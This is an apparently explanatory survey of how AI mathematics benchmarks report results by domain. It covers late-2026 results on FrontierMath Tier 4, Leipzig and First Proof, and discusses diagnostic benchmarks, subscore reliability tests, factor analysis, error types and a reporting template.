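Tools can matter as much, but their benefit evidently depends on how well a model has learned to use them. In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 of the Leipzig questions with web search alone and 90 when it could also run code, though the second run also used a higher effort setting. Without code, the model often spent its whole token budget on repeated searches, and it gave no answer to 16 questions. In the spring, Stump and colleagues had found that earlier models did worse with code than without it, and that they tended to start brute-force computations that timed out.

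A harness is software that calls a model many times, splits up the problem and checks the work. On the easier half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad proof problems from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, one harness raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 55.2% to 69.5%. On the harder half, the score rose from 17.6% to 24.8%, but most of that gain came from 12 problems based on recent contests. On the other 18, which were newly written, the score rose by only 1.6 points. The harness may have helped more where the model had seen similar problems, although with so few problems the difference could also be chance.

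Extra computation doesn't always help. In the September run on the Leipzig questions, GPT-6 Astra solved 91 and its Pro mode 88, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 and its Pro mode 91.

None of these comparisons reports scores by domain, so the published totals can't show whether code, for example, helps more with counting problems than with geometry proofs.

### FrontierMath, Leipzig and First Proof in late 2026

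Epoch AI meant FrontierMath Tier 4 to last as a test. Mathematicians, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. When the tier appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Two of the tier's 43 problems are public and don't normally count, so this is presumably 40 out of 41.

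GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. The problem's author, the mathematician Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while this solution was close to his own. Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated.

The number of unsolved Leipzig questions also fell. In May 2026, five current models and their predecessors left 41 of the 100 unsolved after one attempt each. By June, after many more attempts and with stronger systems, only two remained, one about permutations and the other about quivers, which are diagrams of arrows used in algebra. The September run solved one of them.

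Some of this progress may come from what newer models saw in training. The questions, though not their answers, had been public since June, and many depend on recent papers that may have been in the training data. For that reason, Stump and colleagues regard the dated series of results as their finding, rather than any single score.

Both of these benchmarks check only final answers. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, has experts grade whole proofs. In October, five systems had 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. The problems came from fields ranging from geometry and topology to statistics and dynamics, and each had a known solution of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round. Every problem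 was solved by at least one system, but the only system based on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, solved none.

### What the recent results can and can't show about domains

These results make a general ceiling very unlikely. If AI systems were stuck at the 2025 level in combinatorics, they couldn't have solved nearly all of the Leipzig questions, many of which are combinatorial. Progress also doesn't seem to have needed a separate module for each domain, as Peñaloza Perez and colleagues thought it might, since the same general-purpose models lead in many fields at once.

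It is harder to refute the narrower claim that a larger model with an ordinary prompt, and no other changes, would have made little further progress in certain domains. GPT-6 Astra's results can't settle this, because the model differs from the models of 2025 in many ways. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need scores by domain for a series of models of different sizes trained by the same method.

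The recent benchmarks also cover the disputed domains unevenly. Of the 100 Leipzig questions, 15 are in enumerative combinatorics (counting) and 22 in algebraic combinatorics, with some overlap. Only two are in Euclidean geometry and one in probability theory, so a model could fail all three and still score 97%.

High totals also don't rule out a weakness in the domains with more questions. GPT-6 Astra missed nine Leipzig questions. If all nine were in enumerative combinatorics, its score there would be 40%. This extreme case is unlikely, but ruling it out requires results by area, and Stump and colleagues published only the number of questions in each area. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a single missed problem can't reveal a pattern.

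A constant disadvantage also becomes much harder to detect as models improve. Suppose again that a model's odds of success in combinatorics are a third of its odds elsewhere. If it scores 50% in combinatorics and 75% elsewhere, about 55 problems per domain are enough to detect the gap 80% of the time. If it scores 94.2% in combinatorics and 98% elsewhere, the same detection rate takes about 400 problems per domain. Saturated benchmarks rarely have that many, so their results could stop showing a gap that still exists.

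Tests that are too hard also make domains difficult to compare. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gave five AI systems 68 open problems collected from the work of Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem, and required proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Two successes are too few to compare domains. Measuring the gaps in today's best models would take a large set of problems, perhaps half of which they can solve.

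## How does a diagnostic benchmark differ from a leaderboard?

A leaderboard ranks models, while a diagnostic benchmark shows where and how a model fails. A diagnostic benchmark therefore needs enough problems of each kind, more detailed grading and published results for every item. Splitting a leaderboard by domain doesn't automatically make it diagnostic, because a domain score based on only a few items can be a worse measure of a model's ability in that domain than the total score.

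### Purpose and design

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that overall scores make it hard to predict how a system will perform in a particular situation. Their example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but was wrong for 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

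They recommend breaking down results by any feature likely to affect performance and building benchmarks that vary those features systematically. They also want researchers to publish each system's result on every item, along with the item's labels. Others can then calculate breakdowns the original team didn't think of.

Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Scores for subsets of a task are far more common. In the data behind *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, 363 benchmarks have such scores and 91 do not.

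| | Leaderboard | Diagnostic benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Rank models | Find out where and how a model fails |
| Items | Problems that some models solve and others fail | Enough problems of each kind, matched in difficulty |
| Grading | Quick and uniform, usually by final answer | May also cover the argument, the type of error or consistency |
| Reporting | One total per model | Scores by group with margins of error, plus results for every item |
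| Useful life | Until the best models score about the same | Until the model makes too few errors to show a pattern |

An item that every model solves is useless for ranking, but it can help diagnose a failure. Suppose a model can find a triangle's area from its three sides, but fails when it must first work out one of the sides. Its success on the easy version shows that the area formula isn't the difficulty.

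A benchmark can stop being useful for diagnosis while it still works as a leaderboard. On a 400-item test, scores of 95% and 90% are far enough apart to rank two models. But the better model has made only 20 errors. If the test covers seven domains, that is about three errors per domain, too few to compare domains reliably. The same test may remain informative for weaker models for years, as MATH does for models that still fail a quarter of its geometry problems.

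### UGMathBench

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *UGMathBench* from the online homework system of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It has 5,062 undergraduate problems in 16 subjects and 111 topics. To prevent cheating, the homework system gives students the same problem with different numbers, and the benchmark includes three such versions of each problem. One version might ask for the slope of y = x³ at x = 2, and another for the slope at x = 5.

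The versions make it possible to measure consistency.

- Average accuracy is the mean score over the three versions.
- Effective accuracy is the share of problems that the model solves in all three versions.
- The reasoning gap is average accuracy minus effective accuracy.
- Robustness efficiency is the reasoning gap divided by effective accuracy. Despite its name, lower is better.

Two models can both average 80% accuracy but have different reasoning gaps. If the first solves every version of 80% of the problems and no version of the rest, its effective accuracy is also 80% and its gap is zero. If the second has an independent 80% chance of solving each of a problem's three versions, its effective accuracy is 0.8³, or 51%, and its gap is 29 points. The first model seems to lack a method for some problems, while the second probably knows the methods but makes slips.

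Xu and colleagues tested 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI's o1-mini did best, with an effective accuracy of 56.3%. Its published robustness efficiency of 20.78% implies a reasoning gap of 11.7 points and an average accuracy of 68.0%. The gap depends on the number of versions, because each extra version is another chance to fail. With two versions instead of three, the second imaginary model's effective accuracy would be 64%.

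The models' average effective accuracy was 62.8% in arithmetic but below 10% in abstract algebra, differential equations and financial mathematics. Part of this difference may come from the answer format. Problems ask for 2.77 answers on average. A model that gets each answer right 90% of the time will fully solve 90% of problems with one answer but only 59% of those with five. Xu and colleagues also limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which could lower accuracy in subjects with long solutions.

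Student records could help separate these effects from real differences in difficulty. On 100 randomly chosen problems, students were right 56.5% of the time on their first attempt and 96.1% on their last. Xu and colleagues don't compare these rates with the models' scores by subject, but the homework system presumably has the data for it.

New versions can also keep a benchmark useful for longer. Xu and colleagues plan to release more once the leading open models reach saturation. The new numbers would lower the score of a model that had memorised the published answers, but not of one that had mastered the methods.

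### Haberman's test

The main objection to domain scores is that they may add little information beyond the total score. Good models tend to do well in every domain, and a score on 15 problems is noisy. A model's total score may therefore predict its performance on new geometry problems better than its geometry score does.

Educational testers have the same problem with subscores, which are scores on one part of an exam. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes that an observed subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts the person's true subscore better than the total score does. The true subscore is the average the person would get over many equivalent sets of questions.

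Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011) give an example in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*. An exam for future primary-school teachers has 30 questions in each of four subjects. One candidate scores 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, and 75 overall, where the average is 78.6. Her true mathematics score can be predicted in two ways:

From her mathematics score: 19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4) = 13.1

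From her total: 19.4 + 0.31 × (75 − 78.6) = 18.3

Each prediction starts at the average and moves towards the candidate's own result. The 0.85 is the reliability of the mathematics score, meaning the correlation between scores on two equivalent sets of questions. The 0.31 depends on how closely the total is related to the true mathematics score.

The choice between the two predictions depends on how accurate each is across all candidates. The mathematics score accounts for 85% of the variance in true mathematics scores, and the total accounts for 76%, so the mathematics score is worth reporting. In the other three subjects, the total predicts the true subject score better than the subscore does.

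Short tests make subscores especially unreliable. Sinharay and colleagues split the mathematics and science questions into three similar forms with ten questions per subject. On the first form, 384 people scored 8 in mathematics and 4 in science. On each of the other forms, only 68% of them scored higher in mathematics than in science. Of the 373 people who had scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science, only about half scored higher in science than in mathematics the next time.

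The same calculation works for language models. Suppose a benchmark has seven equal domains, models average 60% in each, and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points, roughly the spread of total scores on AI4Math. The table shows how much of the variance in true domain accuracy each score would account for.

| Problems per domain | Correlation between true accuracies in two domains | Domain score | Total score |
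|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9 | 75% | 87% |
| 15 | 0.8 | 75% | 78% |
| 15 | 0.6 | 75% | 61% |
| 150 | 0.9 | 97% | 91% |

With 15 problems per domain, as on AI4Math, a domain score passes the test only if the correlation is below about 0.76, but with 150 problems it passes even at 0.9. Sinharay and colleagues give a similar rule of thumb for exams, requiring about 20 questions per subscore and a correlation below about 0.85. In a survey of 25 real exams, 16 had no subscore that passed.

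Benchmark builders can estimate a domain score's value from pilot results. Feinberg and Wainer (2014) provide a shortcut in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*:

value = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × correlation with the rest of the test

The correlation is adjusted for measurement error, and a shortcut value above 1 means that the subscore is worth reporting. In the first row of the table, the domain has a reliability of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.94 with the other six domains together. The shortcut value is 0.90, so the subscore is not worth reporting, which matches the result of the full test.

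A domain score that fails can still be combined with the total. For the candidate above, a weighted combination predicts a true mathematics score of 14.4, and across all candidates this method is slightly more accurate than using the mathematics score alone. On SKYLENAGE, it would pull Llama 4 Maverick's perfect graph theory score towards the model's total of 45%. However, it also makes real strengths and weaknesses look smaller.

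### Common factors in benchmark scores

Factor analysis is a way to find a few underlying quantities that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found one that accounted for 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks.

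Other analyses found more than one factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) identified three, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* cites this disagreement as a sign that the studies don't meet the method's requirements, such as a set of tests that covers all the relevant abilities.

The correlation between benchmarks also depends on which models are included. According to Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between its benchmarks is 0.73, but a wide range of release dates increases such figures. A model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test, so including both raises the correlation between tests. Someone choosing between this year's best models needs to know how the tests correlate among those models alone.

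Two studies of individual questions found strong common factors with some variation around them. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) analysed 29 models on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test in eight subject areas. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the main variation in the answers, close to the 3.1% expected if the exam measured a single ability. But the median rank correlation between pairs of subjects was 0.43, compared with an expected 0.68. Fewer than 1% of simulations with a single ability gave a correlation that low.

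In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) examined 1,000 open models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. They estimated a correlation of 0.965 between the models' ability on science, technology and mathematics questions and their ability on the rest. Even so, choosing the top 50 models by total score would miss about 22% of the 50 best at science, technology and mathematics.

By Haberman's test, a separate science score is probably still useful despite a correlation of 0.965. If both abilities vary equally between models, the total score accounts for about 96% of the variance in scientific ability, but a score based on all 3,153 science questions should be even more accurate. Whether a domain score is useful therefore depends on the number of questions as well as the correlation.

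Most of these studies compare mathematics as a whole with other subjects, but *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) separates some mathematical subjects on MMLU. Models' rankings in elementary mathematics correlated at 0.94 with their overall rankings, compared with only 0.44 for college mathematics. The lower correlation could mean that college mathematics requires a distinct ability, or it could be noise. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), college mathematics was among the MMLU subjects that were worst at separating strong models from weak ones.

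### How gaps can coexist with a common factor

Two domains can differ in difficulty even when models' scores in them are highly correlated. If every model scored 20 points lower in combinatorics than in algebra, the correlation would be 1. The six IMO-AnswerBench models compared earlier average 18 points lower in combinatorics than in algebra, although the correlation between their scores in the two domains is 0.93. A strong common factor is therefore no evidence against the claim that certain domains are hard for all models.

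A single model can also have an unusual profile when most others don't. *Identifying Examinees Who Possess Distinct and Reliable Subscores* (Rios, 2016) addresses this problem in human exams, where some people's subscores can be informative even when subscores add nothing for the group as a whole.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one component accounts for about half of the variance in benchmark scores, and all the benchmarks contribute to it positively. A second, much smaller component combines strong results on tasks where a model acts as an agent with weak results in vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on this second component are all Anthropic's Claude models from 2024 and 2025. The component is only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents at the time.

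Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the common factor. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or developers may be working on many separate abilities in parallel. Benchmark totals would look much the same in both cases. But in the second case, a domain could fall behind if developers stopped working on it, and only separate domain scores would show this.

### Is the mathematical area the right way to split results?

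Grouping problems by area, such as geometry, is convenient because most problems are already labeled that way, but problems from one area can require very different skills. *JE-IRT* (Yao, Jarvis and colleagues, 2025) grouped questions by which models answered them correctly, and the groups only partly matched the usual subjects. Questions that required arithmetic had something in common even when they came from subjects as distant as virology.

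One alternative is to label the skills that each problem requires. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a language model, with checks by experts, to link the problems in three mathematics benchmarks to 35 abilities. These included areas of knowledge and ways of thinking, such as solving a problem in several steps. They then estimated each of 41 models' level in each ability.

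Of the 19 abilities with more than ten problems in every benchmark, 14 had a rank correlation above 0.5 between the estimates from each pair of benchmarks. These correlations don't by themselves show that the abilities are distinct, because a model that is good at everything will score high on every ability in every benchmark. Estimates were unreliable for abilities with fewer than ten problems.

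EvalTree, a method from 2025, builds a tree of skills instead of using a fixed list. A language model describes the skill each problem requires, and the method groups similar descriptions into nested branches. It then finds branches where the model being evaluated does badly. This can reveal a weakness that nobody thought to label, such as trouble with one kind of counting problem. But a model will score low on some small branches by chance, so any weakness found this way needs to be checked on new problems.

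ADeLe rates how demanding each item is on several scales, such as reasoning and specialist knowledge. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model fails only the geometry problems that demand a lot of reasoning, and fails equally demanding algebra problems just as often, geometry itself probably isn't the weakness. The usefulness of these ability estimates depends on how accurate the ratings are.

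### Types of error

Evaluations can also split results by type of error. *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (Golladay and Bani Yaghoub, 2025) tests three models on 30 problems from a little-known Missouri student competition, chosen because models were less likely to have seen them in training. It sorts faulty reasoning into 11 types, such as logical errors, miscalculations and rushed conclusions.

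GPT-4o-mini's most common fault was a logical error, at 39%. Miscalculations made up 30% of DeepSeek-V3's faults and 5% of GPT-4o-mini's. Such differences could be useful to know, since a calculator may help with a miscalculation but not with a faulty argument.

The study is too small, however, to support conclusions about domains. All of DeepSeek-V3's errors in discrete mathematics were logical, but it got only one of those ten problems wrong. Golladay and Bani Yaghoub also describe all three models as notably weak in geometry, but 16 of the models' 30 attempts at geometry problems were fully correct, the same as in calculus, compared with 18 of 30 in discrete mathematics.

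A larger error study, such as ComBench's classification of nearly 3,000 failed attempts, can be much more informative.

### Variety of solution strategies

A model that gets every answer right may still be able to solve each problem in only one way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Accuracy* with 80 American competition problems. They sorted solutions from the problem-solving website AoPS into 217 strategies, counting two solutions as different only if they depended on different key steps.

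In one problem, a solver must count the towers of eight cubes that a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one cube out. Counting separately for each colour left out gives 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260. It is quicker to count the arrangements of all nine cubes. Removing the last cube from each arrangement gives a different eight-cube tower, so the answer is 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!), which is also 1,260.

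Four leading models solved between 95% and 100% of the problems when asked for one solution. Yang and colleagues then asked for as many strategies as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 184 valid ones, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 152, GPT-5.4 produced 151 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 110. The models fell furthest short of the human solutions in geometry and number theory. They also found 50 valid strategies that were not in the human collection.

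The human total comes from a whole online community, so it doesn't show that any one person knows more strategies than a model. Repeating the request turned up somewhat more strategies. On 20 of the problems, the strongest model found 39 of the 55 human strategies over three runs.

Claude solved all 16 geometry problems when asked for one solution to each, but only 12 when asked for several strategies. Counting strategies can therefore reveal differences after accuracy has saturated, but it partly measures how well a model handles an unusual request.

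### Gowers on examples and proofs

In August 2026, Gowers considered whether language models were especially good at finding counterexamples, which are single objects that disprove a general claim. He noted that nearly all of the most famous problems models had solved by then, including the Ramsey and unit distance problems, called for an example or counterexample. Models had also proved difficult general statements, but he thought none of these proofs matched the strongest of the examples.

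Gowers doubts that the logical form of a problem explains the pattern. For instance, Vinogradov's theorem states that every odd number above a certain point is the sum of three primes. Logically, it claims that a certain number exists, namely the point after which the rule always holds. But nobody would call the theorem an example, because the hard part is proving the rule for all the larger odd numbers. A benchmark that labelled problems by logical form alone would group very different tasks together.

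Gowers bases his explanation on how people and models search. Models know a great deal of mathematics and can make many attempts quickly, which suits some ways of finding an example, such as trying standard objects, building one piece by piece or choosing one at random. Other ways require a sense of which directions are promising, which Gowers calls a "nose". For instance, a mathematician may try to prove the opposite of a claim and use the point where the proof fails to construct a counterexample.

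The evidence for this difference is mostly informal. When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, he often got a supposed reduction to a narrower problem, sometimes several in a row without real progress. A model's solution often amazed experts at first, but they then decided that a specialist could have found it with a small hint. Gowers expected models to improve quickly and his description to become outdated.

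A diagnostic benchmark could test whether the type of search a problem requires explains models' failures better than its area of mathematics does. Half of the problems would have many candidate solutions that a program can check quickly, and the other half would have too many possibilities to search without good judgement. Both halves would need the same mix of areas and similar solve rates among human experts. If models did much better on the first half, the type of search would be the better explanation.

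### A reporting template

The template below covers one model in one domain and uses invented figures. A full report would repeat it for every domain and also give the total.

| What to report | Example for geometry |
|---|---|
| Item count | 150 problems, none of them variants of one another |
| Score and interval | 96 correct, or 64%; 95% Wilson interval 56% to 71% |
| Value beyond the total | Across the tested models, the domain score accounts for 95% of the variance in true accuracy, the total for 88% |
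| Difficulty | The same group of contestants solved 41% of the geometry problems and 43% of the algebra problems |
| Labels | Two people labelled every problem independently and agreed on 91%; a third settled the rest |
| Answer format | 66 of 90 numerical answers correct (73%); 30 of 60 proofs correct (50%) |
| Grading | A program checked the numerical answers; two mathematicians marked each proof |
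| Test conditions | Exact model version and prompt; one attempt per problem; no tools; 3 responses reached the length limit |
| Item selection | No model helped to choose the problems |
| Item-level data | A public file with one row per problem and model |

Each row of the public file should contain the problem number, the domain and any other skill labels, the human solve rate, the answer format, the model's response and its grade. Listing the answer formats separately would let a reader see that this imaginary model has more trouble with geometry proofs than with numerical answers, which the 64% alone does not show.

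Publishing the problems makes errors easier to find, but future models may train on them. Builders who want to keep a test in use can withhold the problem texts and full responses but still publish the labels and grades. They can also release a random sample of problems from each domain so outsiders can check the labels and reference answers.
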